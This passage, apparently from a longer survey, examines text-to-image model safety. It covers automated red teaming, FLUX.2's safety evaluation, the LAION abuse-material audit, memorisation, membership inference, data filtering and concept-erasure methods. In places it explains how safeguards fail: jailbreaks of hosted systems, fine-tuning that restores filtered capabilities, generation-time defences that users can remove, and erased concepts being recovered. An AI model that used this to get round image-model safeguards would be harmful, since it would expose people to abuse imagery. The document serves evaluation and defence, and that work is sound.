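ART is an example of automated red teaming, in which language and vision models propose the test prompts and grade the results. A program can run thousands of tests that would take human testers weeks, but the rate it reports covers only the prompts it keeps. If 50 of 10,000 harmless prompts lead to an unsafe picture, an efficient program might return 80 prompts, 40 of which produce one. Its success rate would be 50%, while an ordinary user's risk would be 0.5% per prompt. The 50% rate is evidence that failures exist and can be found,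 but it gives almost no information about how often people run into them.

Detector error is worst when ordinary prompts rarely produce unsafe pictures. The right-hand column of the table above also describes a test in which 10,000 harmless prompts yield 50 unsafe pictures. The detector flags 438 pictures, of which 398 (91%) are harmless. Testers therefore need to look at the flagged pictures before making any claim about rare failures from ordinary prompts. A comparison between two models can also be unfair. If a program searches for prompts that make one model fail and testers then run those prompts on the other, the second model has an advantage, just as newer models have on I2P.

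### The tests of FLUX.2

The developers of open models also test them before release, but they have published few results. The most detailed account from 2026 is probably Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), which appeared in February. It concentrates on two kinds of content: non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images of a real person made or shared without consent, and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The company describes four layers of safeguards:

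1. Before training, it filters known CSAM and several categories of nude and pornographic material out of the data. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British non-profit, helps with the CSAM. The company hopes that a model with less of this material will also be less able to combine lawful features into an unlawful picture.
2. After the main training, it fine-tunes the model in several rounds to suppress certain concepts, both in pictures made from text and in edits of uploaded pictures.
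3. At deployment, it relies on licences and filters. Its hosted services filter sexual content, hate, violence and gore, and depictions of self-harm, and they attach a signed record to each picture showing that it is AI-generated. The company also has a reporting arrangement with the American National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.
4. After deployment, it watches for misuse on its own services and among developers who use the open models. It sends takedown requests, may ban users, and takes reports at a dedicated email address.

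Only the first two layers are part of the weights, so only these are certain to be present in every unmodified download.

Black Forest Labs commissioned Cinder, an online trust and safety company, to test five models before their release. These were FLUX.2 [dev], with 32 billion parameters, and four smaller [klein] models, which come in base and faster distilled versions with 4 or 9 billion parameters. Cinder tested checkpoints, or saved copies, from early, intermediate and final stages of development. It also ran the same evaluation on leading open-weight models from other companies.

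The evaluation used about 3,800 prompts, some with text alone and others with uploaded pictures. Cinder's testers made both direct and disguised requests, and tried to get the models to alter or combine pictures of people. Human labellers classified the results. For NCII, their criteria included whether the picture showed an undressed person and whether that person was still identifiable. For CSAM, they used criteria consistent with legal definitions. They also noted how a model had avoided a request, for example by ignoring part of the prompt or cropping the picture, and the developers used these notes to adjust the fine-tuning.

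The five FLUX.2 models had less than a tenth as many violations as other popular open-weight models, including models that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had developed or funded. Black Forest Labs' fine-tuning after the main training had reduced violations by 77% to 98% compared with earlier checkpoints. The [klein] models, which are the ones most people can run at home, did best. Further tests with Cinder suggested that standard moderation could remove nearly all the remaining violations. Black Forest Labs writes in the model card for the smallest base model that it approved the [klein] releases based on the final round of tests.

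Cinder's evaluation has several strengths. People judged the images, so a nudity detector's errors don't affect the result. Cinder evaluated other companies' models in the same way and tested editing as well as generation. The FLUX.2 models are among the most capable open models, so they didn't do well merely because they were weak. The tenfold difference is too large for a few mistaken labels to explain.

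It is much harder to judge how safe the models are in absolute terms. The company's chart gives each model's violation rate relative to the worst one tested, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0, and the accompanying text gives no absolute rates. A model with a tenth of Hunyuan's rate would fail on 6% of the prompts if Hunyuan failed on 60%, but on only 0.5% if Hunyuan failed on 5%. The 77% reduction in violations from earlier checkpoints also comes without absolute rates, so the remaining 23% could be a lot or a little. That reduction measures only the second layer, because the company filters the training data before there is any checkpoint to test.

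Black Forest Labs chose the tester, set its task and published the results, and it had a commercial interest in the outcome. That alone doesn't make the results wrong, but outsiders can't easily check them, because the company has not published the prompts with the results and the law limits who could repeat the CSAM tests.

The comparison was also probably uneven. Black Forest Labs used the findings on early checkpoints to improve later ones, while the other companies had no such opportunity to improve their models. If the final evaluation reused the earlier prompts or close variants, part of the tenfold gap would come from adjusting the model to this test. The company doesn't say whether the final prompts were new.

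The mix of prompts also differed between models. Cinder tested models on both generating and editing images if they could do both, and the rest on one task only. Suppose a model fails on 2% of text prompts and 20% of editing prompts, for an overall rate of 11% with equal numbers of each. A text-only model that fails on 5% would look safer, even though it fails more often on text prompts. Reporting a separate rate for each task would have avoided this misleading comparison.

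It is also unclear whether each model was tested on all 3,800 prompts or whether that is the total across all models. If a model failed on 1% of 3,800 prompts, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.7% to 1.4%. If ten models had split the prompts, with 380 each, the interval would run from about 0.3% to 2.7%. Only the narrower interval would support a fairly precise ranking of the FLUX.2 models.

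Finally, Cinder tested the models only as released. Black Forest Labs acknowledges that the evaluation could not directly measure resistance to hostile modification, such as through fine-tuning or LoRAs. It expects the built-in safeguards to increase the expertise, data and computing power that an attacker needs. It may be right, but it gives no measurements. Resistance to modification matters more here than for most models because the company recommends [klein] 4B Base specifically for fine-tuning and LoRA training, and the model's Hugging Face page showed 229,349 downloads in a single month.

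The tests are decent evidence that an unmodified FLUX.2 model resists requests for these two kinds of content much better than its open competitors did in early 2026. They also suggest that fine-tuning before release can make a large difference. The factor of ten is less certain, and it doesn't apply to violence, hate or other subjects that Cinder didn't test.

### What other releases report

The FLUX.2 results don't automatically apply to FLUX 3 Image Klein, which is a different model with new weights. Black Forest Labs' October announcement gives detailed measurements of the new model's quality and speed. The model scores 91 Elo points above FLUX.2 [klein] 9B for generating images from text and 70 points above it for editing. (Elo, a rating system from chess, turns the results of pairwise comparisons into a score.) These scores don't measure how often the model produces prohibited images,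 and a model that follows instructions better could also follow harmful ones better.

Krea describes safety testing in its model card for Krea 2, dated 22 June 2026, but gives no failure rates. It reports several rounds of internal and external evaluation, including adversarial tests, on sexually explicit content, NCII, child safety and other high-risk categories. It doesn't name the outside testers or give the number of prompts. It concludes that the models showed "high resilience against violative inputs", which could describe a failure rate of 0.1% or 5%. Black Forest Labs uses the same phrase in its card for FLUX.2 [klein].

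Krea's card also gives a single verdict for two different models. Krea 2 Raw is the base model meant for fine-tuning, and Krea 2 Turbo has had additional training and distillation. The two may well differ in how they respond to harmful prompts if fine-tuning makes a model resist them, as the FLUX.2 results suggest.

Claims about image quality are easier to compare than claims about prohibited images. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) cites LMArena, a public site where users choose between two pictures made from the same prompt without knowing which models made them. In April 2026 Alibaba's model ranked ninth overall and first among Chinese models, with an Elo score of 1168. The site ranks several companies' models together, and anyone can look up the results. For prohibited images, a customer comparing Krea 2 with FLUX.2 has only a relative chart from one company and a qualitative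 description from the other. It would help if publishers gave the number of prompts and the absolute failure rate for each category, which they could do without revealing the prompts.

### From open models to closed ones

Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that two hosted systems, ChatGPT and SpaceXAI's Grok, also produced prohibited images. Whether a result from an open model predicts such failures depends on what the test measured.

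On a hosted service, a prohibited picture reaches the user only if the prompt passes the input check, the model produces the picture and the output filter misses it. Suppose 40% of a set of harmful prompts pass the input check, the model produces a prohibited picture for 20% of those, and the output filter misses 10% of these pictures. The user then sees a prohibited picture on 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.8% of attempts. Someone who runs the same weights without filters would see a rate nearer to 20%.

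An outsider who measures a 0.8% rate of prohibited images can't tell how much of it is due to the model and how much to the filters. A service with no input check, a model that fails on 2% of prompts and an output filter that misses 40% of the prohibited images would have this rate. So would a service whose model fails more often but whose filters catch more, and that service would produce far more prohibited images if its filters failed. With an open model, testers can switch the filters off and measure the network separately. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* does this. Success rates from such tests can't be assumed to hold for a hosted product, and in most cases they will probably be too high.

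A closed model is more likely to share an open model's weakness than to show it at the same rate. Open and closed models learn from similar kinds of data with similar methods, so if harmless prompts sometimes produce unsafe pictures on several unrelated open models, they probably do on some closed models too, though filters may catch most of these pictures before anyone sees them. A weakness that comes from one component, such as an old text encoder, should carry over only to systems that share that component, and outsiders often don't know what a closed system contains.

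Models that a company both publishes and hosts would allow a more direct check. Researchers could run the same harmless prompts through the downloaded FLUX 3 Image Klein and through Black Forest Labs' own service, and have the same people label the images without knowing which version made them. The difference would show the combined effect of the service's filters and prompt rewriting on how often harmless prompts produce prohibited images. Researchers would need to run both versions at about the same time, in case the company changes the hosted one.

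## Auditing and filtering the training data

Outsiders could investigate which pictures the first Stable Diffusion models were trained on because the training data came from LAION-5B, a public index. LAION (2023), the non-profit that compiled the index, reports that it has more than 5.85 billion entries, each linking to a picture on the public web. An entry also includes a description of the picture and a rating of whether it may be unsafe, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Anyone with a copy could search the descriptions, sort the entries by rating or follow the links.

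### The Stanford audit

In September 2023, a researcher who had seen suspicious keywords in the descriptions tipped off David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory (Fortune, 2023). That December, Thiel published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), an audit of the index for child sexual abuse material.

The audit relied mainly on hashes, which are short codes computed from a file. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, stays similar when someone resizes or re-saves a picture. Child-protection organisations keep databases of hashes of known abuse images, so auditors can check for matches without looking at the pictures. Thiel also used classifiers and searches for similar pictures to find candidates that were not yet in any database.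 According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers did not view abuse content. They reported matches to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where possible.

The audit found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside experts validated 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. The validated links were about one in 5.8 million entries. The researchers thought this was probably a significant undercount. They had started from entries that LAION's own classifier had tagged as unsafe, so they would have missed abuse images it had rated safe.

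It is less clear how much these images affected the models. According to a passage of the report quoted by 404 Media, they probably had some influence, but not necessarily a large one beyond the model's ability to combine sexual activity and children. The report also describes repeated copies of the same image as a problem because they reinforce the likeness of specific victims.

### Withdrawal and the cleaned index

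LAION withdrew the index on 19 December 2023 and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, the following August. LAION (2024) explains that it compared hashes of the original pictures and links with lists from the Internet Watch Foundation, the Canadian centre and Thiel. The lists overlapped, and together led to the removal of 2,236 links, including Stanford's 1,008. LAION did not have to open any suspect link because it had computed its own hashes in early 2023 for another purpose.

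Anyone who compares a cleaned index with the old one can see which links were removed. To avoid exposing the few that led to abuse images, LAION removed millions of other entries at the same time. The "research" version leaves out about 65 million entries that had both a very high unsafe score and suspicious keywords. The "research-safe" version uses a lower cut-off and leaves out about 176 million, including most of the sexual content. People who hold old copies can clean them by deleting everything that is missing from the new index.

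LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and says it refutes claims of many thousands of links. It is an upper bound only for exact matches with material these organisations already knew about. A re-saved copy of a known image would have a different cryptographic hash, and a new image would not be on any list. But many of the links LAION counted were probably dead. The true number could therefore be higher or lower, though nothing LAION found suggests it was a large share of the index.

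LAION also complained that it had learned of the findings from journalists one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. The complaint seems fair, because earlier notice would have let LAION take the index down before the public learned what was in it. However, it would not have removed existing copies of the index or the pictures themselves, which were on other people's websites.

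The models had also been public for more than a year by then. The Stanford report recommended that distribution of models trained on LAION-5B cease "where feasible", and PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) notes that Runway later removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face. Thiel told PBS that legitimate platforms could stop offering older versions for download. This would at least make them harder to find.

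### What outsiders can't check today

Outside researchers cannot repeat this audit on most recent open-weight models. FLUX.2 [dev], for example, comes without a list of data sources, so they cannot check Black Forest Labs' account of its filtering with the Internet Watch Foundation. They can look for signs of poor filtering in the model's output, but a model that refuses a request may still have learned from data that should have been removed, and then been trained to suppress the result.

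Stanford scanned only LAION's index, which makes LAION look worse than its competitors regardless of the quality of its data. Fortune points out that other public datasets may contain abuse images too. A private collection scraped from the same web could have the same problem, and no outsider would find out. LAION argues that openness is safer because anyone can inspect a public dataset and help correct it. Outsiders could inspect LAION's dataset, but correcting it was much harder because LAION could only ask holders of old copies to clean or delete them.

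### How often models copy their training pictures

A model can learn what bicycles look like from millions of photographs without being able to reproduce any one of them. Memorisation means that it can reproduce a particular picture almost exactly. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, showed that Stable Diffusion 1.4 sometimes does. (Later papers usually cite this work under the name of a co-author, Nicholas Carlini.) They measured the distance between a generated picture a and a training picture b as

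ℓ₂(a, b) = √( Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d )

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are corresponding colour values in the two pictures, on a scale from 0 to 1, and d is the number of values. The distance is 0 for identical pictures, and they counted anything up to 0.15 as a near copy. Two pictures would be at that limit if every colour value differed by 0.15, or about 38 of the usual 255 steps. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG puts it only about 0.02 from the original. A generated portrait of Barack Obama was easy to recognise but more than 0.3 away from every training picture, so it did not count as a near copy.

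"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" took the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 images from each, 175 million in all. Measuring the distance between images identified 94 training pictures that the model had copied, and inspection by eye raised the total to 109, about one in 3,200 of those tried. The rate for ordinary training pictures must be far lower, because the most-duplicated pictures are the most likely to be copied. Most of the copied pictures showed a recognisable person.

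Duplicates matter because the network trains on a repeated picture many times. Most of the copied pictures had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (2023) cites an estimate that almost a third of the two billion pictures used to train the first Stable Diffusion were near-duplicates, but the model copied very few of them.

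Duplication isn't strictly necessary for memorisation either. Google's closed model Imagen reproduced 3 of the 500 most unusual pictures in its training set, each of which occurred only once. The same test on Stable Diffusion found no copies among 10,000 pictures. This difference suggests that Imagen memorised more than Stable Diffusion, and is better evidence than the figure Nasr and colleagues emphasise, that Imagen copied 23 of its 1,000 most-duplicated pictures. That figure isn't directly comparable with Stable Diffusion's 109 copies, which came from a pool 350 times as large, most of it less heavily duplicated.

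### Memorisation in newer models

Developers responded by removing near-duplicates. While preparing Stable Diffusion 3, Esser and colleagues trained small test models with and without this step, and found about a fifth as many potentially memorised pictures with it. They don't report the same comparison for the full-sized model.

The text encoder may be a second cause. Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, note that CLIP's training concentrates a caption's meaning in one marker at its end. Stable Diffusion 1.4 takes 77 tokens of input and fills any unused places by repeating that marker. All the previously reported memorised prompts had fewer than 40 tokens, so the network received more than 30 near-copies of the same summary of the caption. When Kim and No replaced the repeated markers and masked the one at the caption's end,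 copying fell sharply and image quality was maintained.

Exact copying is also much rarer in Stable Diffusion 2.1, which fills the empty places differently. Kim and No take this as support for their explanation. But *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) notes that the second generation was also trained on deduplicated data. Because both changes were made at once, the drop doesn't show how much each contributed. The experiments on version 1.4 are better evidence for the encoder's role, because they changed only the text input and not the weights.

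Stable Diffusion 2 still copies in a looser sense, in that many of its outputs reproduce a template, meaning a layout that many training pictures share, such as the same product photograph with different patterns. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) compared the model's outputs with the picture linked to each prompt and could not confirm any case of memorisation. When they compared the outputs with all the candidate pictures, 189 of 197 prompts tested positive.

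Majhi and Bagchi's main concern is that most memorisation tests have no reliable error rate. A picture generated from a caption will usually resemble the photograph the caption describes, whether or not the model has memorised it. A test that ignored this wrongly flagged 596 of 2,365 control pictures. Majhi and Bagchi instead compared each suspected case of memorisation with control pictures, matching every picture against images generated from its own caption. They set the test so that, on average, at most 5% of the pictures it flagged would be mistakes. This test, which looks for typical copying, confirmed 36 of 61 known suspects for Stable Diffusion 1.4. A variant that looks for occasional strong copying confirmed about 46.

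Memorisation also seems to pass from one model to the next. The same audit confirmed 30 memorised pictures for RealisticVision 5.1, a community fine-tune of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and 29 of them were among the 36 confirmed for version 1.4. Cleaning the index therefore does not remove memorised pictures from the derivatives of a model already trained on it. Several countermeasures applied during generation reduced the 36 pictures to between 0 and 11, but whoever runs the model can leave them out, as with the safety filter.

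Models trained on small datasets are more likely to copy their training pictures. Majhi and Bagchi trained tiny models on different numbers of pictures for the same number of steps. With 200 training pictures, 401 of 500 outputs were copies. With 1,000 there were 2, and with 5,000 none. Tripling the training time for 1,000 pictures raised the number of copies from 2 to 24. People who fine-tune a large model on a few dozen photographs may see similar copying, although Majhi and Bagchi trained their models from scratch.

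Much less is known about current models. Kim and No write that nobody has systematically examined Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX for memorisation. Majhi and Bagchi's audit needs the training images, which the publishers of most new models have not released.

### Was this picture in the training set?

If the training data has a public index, a photographer can look up a picture there. If the data is undisclosed, the alternative is a membership test, which tries to infer from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a given picture. These tests are usually based on the idea that a network should estimate the noise in a picture slightly better if it trained on that picture.

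In early tests on small models, Nasr and colleagues identified 71% of training pictures while wrongly flagging only 1% of others. Such models are trained on each picture hundreds or thousands of times, whereas Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on most of its pictures about once. In *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models*, Liang and You (2024) found another flaw in earlier tests of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The training pictures came from LAION and the comparison pictures from a different collection, so a test could succeed by recognising the collection. A classifier that never used the model identified 90% of the training pictures and wrongly flagged 12% of the others.

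They repeated the tests with both groups of pictures drawn from LAION. The usual measure, AUC, is the probability that a random training picture scores higher than a random outside picture, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Three tests based on noise estimates scored between 0.59 and 0.76 in the old set-up, but between 0.51 and 0.54 in the fair one. Two tests that train a classifier on the model's internal signals did better, but they wrongly flagged between 27% and 42% of outside pictures, which could lead photographers to falsely accuse the developer of using their work.

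*Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (2026) reports that a newer method, which needs only a model's outputs, gets better results than earlier tests across several models, including closed ones. The results on closed models are hard to check because outsiders have no confirmed list of the training pictures.

The paper also tests whole datasets, which is more promising because weak signals add up. If a test has an AUC of 0.53 and its scores follow two bell curves of equal width, the averages of the two groups differ by about 0.11 standard deviations, which is too little to judge a single picture. With 2,500 pictures in each group, that difference is nearly four standard errors, far more than chance would explain. But the comparison pictures would have to match the suspect ones very closely, because a small difference in style could produce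 the same gap. An artist's unpublished work from the same period might be suitable, if enough of it existed.

### Removing material before training

Filtering the training data is the earliest safeguard a developer can use, and users can't switch it off. Later safeguards have to suppress what the model has already learned, and filtering leaves less to suppress. It works best against the copying of particular pictures, since a model can't memorise a photograph that wasn't in its training data. This is a strong reason to remove known abuse images, whatever the effect on the model's other abilities.

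The drawback is that a developer has to choose the filter before training, the most expensive stage. If the filter misses something, fully correcting the mistake means training again. LAION had filtered its index for abuse material before the original release, but concluded from the audit that such filters are not reliable enough without hash lists from expert organisations.

Stable Diffusion 2 was the best-known attempt to filter out a whole category of training images. Its developers used LAION's unsafe score to exclude the pictures most likely to be sexual. Researchers later showed that the model could still produce explicit images, and many users stayed with Stable Diffusion 1.5 because they disliked the filtered version. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) compared versions 1.5, 2.1 and XL and found that only XL improved safety substantially in all its case studies. These findings don't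 isolate the effect of the filter, because Stable Diffusion 2 also had a new text encoder and deduplicated training data.

A filter can also fail because models combine things they learned separately. A model that has seen cats and space suits can draw a cat in a space suit. Similarly, a model may combine lawful pictures of children with lawful adult content to produce abuse images, even if its training set contained none. Child-safety organisations therefore recommend keeping pictures of children out of datasets that include adult sexual content.

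### A controlled comparison

Few studies have trained otherwise identical image models with and without filtering the training data. The most thorough is *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* by Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025). They filtered pictures of children out of two datasets and trained models on the full and filtered versions, using the same starting weights and data order. They then tested whether the models could still generate a child wearing glasses, which served as a lawful stand-in for abuse material.

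The first difficulty was detecting the pictures of children. Of more than 20 automatic detectors compared, the best found 93.9% of these pictures in a sample from CC3M, the smaller dataset, but it also wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without children. On LAION-Face, the larger dataset, it found 87.3% of the pictures of children. A more accurate combination of detectors would have taken an estimated 11,920 days to run on LAION-Face.

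People then judged the generated images. Creţu and colleagues calculated how many attempts a user would need for a 95% chance of at least one success:

| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures before filtering | 2.3 million | 34.3 million |
| Pictures of children left after filtering (estimate) | 9,800 | 519,000 |
| Attempts needed with the filtered model | 12 | 9 |
| Extra attempts after fine-tuning, compared with the unfiltered model | 1 | 0 |
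| Increase in the child's apparent age from filtering | 7.9 years | 7.3 years |
| The same increase after fine-tuning | 2.6 years | 3.3 years |

Twelve attempts correspond to a success rate of about 22% per image, so the filtered models had kept much of the ability. The filter's largest effect was to make the children look older. Fine-tuning on pictures of children reversed more than half of that effect and removed nearly all of the difficulty that filtering had added.

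A better detector might make the first result look much stronger, but it probably wouldn't change the second. To imitate a perfect filter, Creţu and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 1.4 for a cartoon character that first appeared after the model's training. Prompts alone never produced it. After they fine-tuned the model on pictures of the character, 87 of 100 images showed it wearing glasses, a combination they wanted to test. They conclude that filtering offers limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones.

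That conclusion seems right for anyone willing to fine-tune, but the evidence is weaker for people who only type prompts. Glasses are a simple addition to a face, and a more complex combination might be harder for a filtered model to produce. The models tested were also much smaller than commercial ones. Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to be less effective on larger datasets, because the same detection rate leaves more pictures in the data, but their two datasets differ in content as well as size. No comparable experiment on a model of FLUX's size appears to have been published.

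Filtering also affected harmless pictures. The model trained on filtered LAION-Face had more trouble drawing playgrounds, probably because most of the playground pictures in that dataset included children. Both filtered models drew older-looking mothers. A broader filter can block more. After OpenAI researchers removed people from GLIDE's training data, they could not get the model to draw any, but few users would want a general image model with that limitation.

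## Steering a model away from a concept or editing it out

A developer who finds a problem after training can change the generation process or edit the model's weights. Safe Latent Diffusion changes only the generation process. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), Unified Concept Editing (UCE) and their successors change the weights, so the file users download includes the defence. Most of the experiments use Stable Diffusion 1.4.

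### Subtracting a concept during generation

The simplest method is to use the unwanted concept as the negative prompt in the guidance formula. This often changes the whole picture, and users can no longer use the negative prompt for anything else. Safe Latent Diffusion, which Schramowski and colleagues published together with the I2P prompts, adds a third noise estimate instead. At each step the network estimates the noise for the user's prompt c, for the empty prompt ∅, and for a list of unwanted subjects u, such as violence and nudity. The program then computes

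ε̂ = ε(z_t, ∅) + s · [ε(z_t, c) − ε(z_t, ∅) − γ]

γ = μ · [ε(z_t, u) − ε(z_t, ∅)]

The term γ is the safety correction, and the program chooses its weight μ separately for each number in the latent. It sets μ to 0 where the prompt's estimate exceeds the unwanted estimate by at least a threshold λ. Elsewhere μ grows with the gap between the two estimates, up to 1. (The printed formula takes the larger of 1 and the scaled gap, but the text describes a cap, which requires the smaller.)

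In the earlier guidance example, an unconditional estimate of 0.20, a prompt estimate of 0.30 and s = 7.5 gave 0.95. The method's medium setting has a λ of 0.01 and multiplies the gap by 1,000, so μ is nearly always 0 or 1. If the unwanted estimate is 0.25, the prompt's estimate exceeds it by more than λ, so μ = 0 and the result stays at 0.95. If the unwanted estimate is 0.34, then μ = 1, γ = 0.14, and the result is 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.10 − 0.14) = −0.10.

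The correction usually starts after some warm-up steps to preserve the overall composition. Schramowski and colleagues propose four settings, from "weak", which starts after 15 steps, to "max", which starts immediately. On I2P, these settings reduced the share of inappropriate pictures from 39% to 29%, 19%, 13% and 9%, respectively. A plain negative prompt reduced it to 18%, so only the two strongest settings clearly beat it. The classifiers' false-positive rate was also about 9%, so many of the pictures still flagged at the strongest setting may have been harmless.

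Researchers usually measure side effects with two scores. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares the statistics of many generated pictures with those of real photographs, and a lower value means a closer match. A CLIP score measures how well each picture fits its prompt, with higher scores meaning a better fit. Safe Latent Diffusion raised FID from 14.4 to between 15.8 and 18.8, while the fit to the prompt hardly changed.

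In a user study, people rated the method's pictures as equal to or better than the originals about 60% to 64% of the time. Schramowski and colleagues read this as a slight preference for their method, but the figure includes ties. If 26% of comparisons were ties and the rest split evenly, it would be 63% without any preference.

The method needs no training, but the third estimate increases the network's computation at each step by about half. Anyone who runs the code can leave the method out. It also depends on the model having learned what it should avoid, so Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing all inappropriate material from training data. One of their results weakens this advice, because the method worked even better on Stable Diffusion 2, whose training data had been filtered.

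### Training the subtraction into the weights

ESD makes a similar subtraction part of the network. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, keep a frozen copy of the original model, with weights θ*, and train a second copy, with weights θ, to meet this target:

ε_θ(z_t, c) ← ε_θ*(z_t, ∅) − η · [ε_θ*(z_t, c) − ε_θ*(z_t, ∅)]

Here c is the concept's name, the bracket is the name's effect on the original model's noise estimate, and η sets the strength of the erasure. The edited model therefore learns to shift its noise estimate in the opposite direction when given the name.

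The target comes from a statement about probabilities. Gandikota and colleagues want each picture x to become less likely the more strongly the original model associates it with c:

P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c | x)^η

By Bayes' rule, P_old(c | x) is proportional to P_old(x | c) / P_old(x). Taking the logarithm and then the gradient with respect to x gives

∇log P_old(x) − η · [∇log P_old(x | c) − ∇log P_old(x)]

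Each gradient is the direction in which to change a picture to make it more probable. A diffusion model's noise estimate is this gradient with the sign reversed and the scale changed, so replacing each gradient with the matching estimate gives the ESD target.

With the numbers from the earlier example and η = 1, the target is 0.20 − (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.10. Ordinary guidance then amplifies the reversal. If the unconditional estimate stays at 0.20, the guided value is 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.10 − 0.20) = −0.55, compared with 0.95 before the edit.

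Training takes 1,000 updates and uses no outside images, only partly denoised ones generated by the model being edited. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters, so it mainly affects prompts that name the concept. This makes it suitable for removing an artist's style. ESD-u trains the other layers and also affects prompts that don't mention the concept. Gandikota and colleagues use it to remove nudity, which often appears when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

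At η = 1, ESD-u reduced the number of pictures with exposed body parts on I2P from 796 to 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0, with its filtered training data, produced 417. Stronger erasure did more damage to pictures of ten unrelated kinds of object:

| Strength η | Reduction in nudity | Fall in recognition of other objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Raising the value from 1 to 10 removed about half of the remaining nudity but caused almost five times as much damage. *CRCE* (2025) points out that ESD causes this damage partly because it doesn't account for other concepts, related or unrelated.

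Erasing whole classes of object was harder. A classifier recognised 78.2% of the original model's pictures of ten classes. After ESD-u erased a class, this fell to an average of 12.6% for that class, but it also fell to 63.2% for the others. The edit for "church" often removed only details such as crosses, and the classifier still recognised a church in 54.2% of the pictures. The edit for "French horn" removed the object almost completely, but the classifier then recognised over a third fewer pictures of the other classes.

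A user can't disable ESD by leaving out a line of code, as they can with Safe Latent Diffusion. But Gandikota and colleagues overstated this protection when they wrote that users could not circumvent the erasure even with access to the weights, since later researchers have recovered erased concepts.

### Solving for new attention weights

UCE replaces training with a calculation. In a cross-attention layer, a matrix W turns the embedding c of a word into a key or a value, W·c. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, look for a new matrix that treats an unwanted word like a harmless one and leaves other words alone. If W₀ is the original matrix, they choose W to minimise

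Σ_E ‖W·cᵢ − W₀·cᵢ*‖² + Σ_P ‖W·cⱼ − W₀·cⱼ‖²

E is the list of concepts to erase, cᵢ* is the replacement for concept cᵢ, and P is the list of concepts to preserve. This is a least-squares problem, like fitting a line to points, and it has an exact solution:

W = (Σ_E W₀cᵢ*cᵢᵀ + Σ_P W₀cⱼcⱼᵀ) · (Σ_E cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ_P cⱼcⱼᵀ)⁻¹

The calculation takes less than a minute. In a small example with invented embeddings, the first number stands for small spots of colour and the second for paint. "Mosaic" is (1, 0), "painting" is (0, 1), and "pointillism", a style of painting in dots, is (1, 1). Let W₀ be the identity matrix, which leaves every embedding unchanged. The task is to erase pointillism by turning it into painting, while preserving mosaic.

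With semicolons separating the rows of each matrix, the first bracket is [1 0; 1 1] and the second is [2 1; 1 1], whose inverse is [1 −1; −1 2]. Their product is

W = [1 −1; 0 1]

This matrix sends pointillism from (1, 1) to (0, 1), the original output for painting, and leaves mosaic at (1, 0). However, it sends painting, which was on neither list, from (0, 1) to (−1, 1), so a request for an ordinary painting now also pushes the picture away from spots of colour.

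Adding painting to the preservation list changes the solution to

W = [2/3 −1/3; 0 1]

Pointillism now goes to (1/3, 1), mosaic to (2/3, 0) and painting to (−1/3, 1). A third of the unwanted style remains, and both preserved concepts have moved by a third. No matrix could meet all three requirements, because pointillism's embedding is the sum of the other two, and a matrix always maps a sum of inputs to the sum of their outputs. Embeddings in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 768 numbers, which leaves much more room to change one concept without moving others, but related concepts still overlap.

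The calculation also fails if the lists are too short. With only pointillism listed, the second bracket would be [1 1; 1 1], which has no inverse. *Empty SPACE* (2026) presents UCE's objective with a third term that guarantees an inverse and helps preserve other concepts.

Gandikota and colleagues tested how far the method scales by erasing some of 1,000 artists and preserving the rest. With 100 erased, FID was 15.1, close to the original 14.5. With 500 erased, FID rose to 72.4, the CLIP score fell from 31.3 to 21.1, and the edited model largely stopped following ordinary prompts.

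### Erasing many concepts at once

*MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), short for mass concept erasure, combines a closed-form edit with LoRA. The method is based on the observation that a text encoder mixes information between words. In a prompt about a puppy, the embeddings of the surrounding words carry enough information to produce a puppy even without the embedding of "puppy" itself. Editing only the concept's name therefore leaves part of the concept in the prompt.

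The method has three stages:

1. A calculation much like UCE's changes the keys and values of the surrounding words. It makes them match those of the same words in a prompt with a generic term instead of the concept.
2. For each concept, the developers generate eight pictures, mark where the concept appears, and train a separate LoRA to reduce the attention between that region and the concept's name.
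3. A second closed-form calculation merges all the LoRAs into one set of weights. Simply averaging them makes them interfere with each other.

In the second stage, Lu and colleagues train mostly on the later denoising steps. The early steps don't yet determine whose face a portrait will show, so changing them to erase one person named Paul would also affect portraits of other Pauls.

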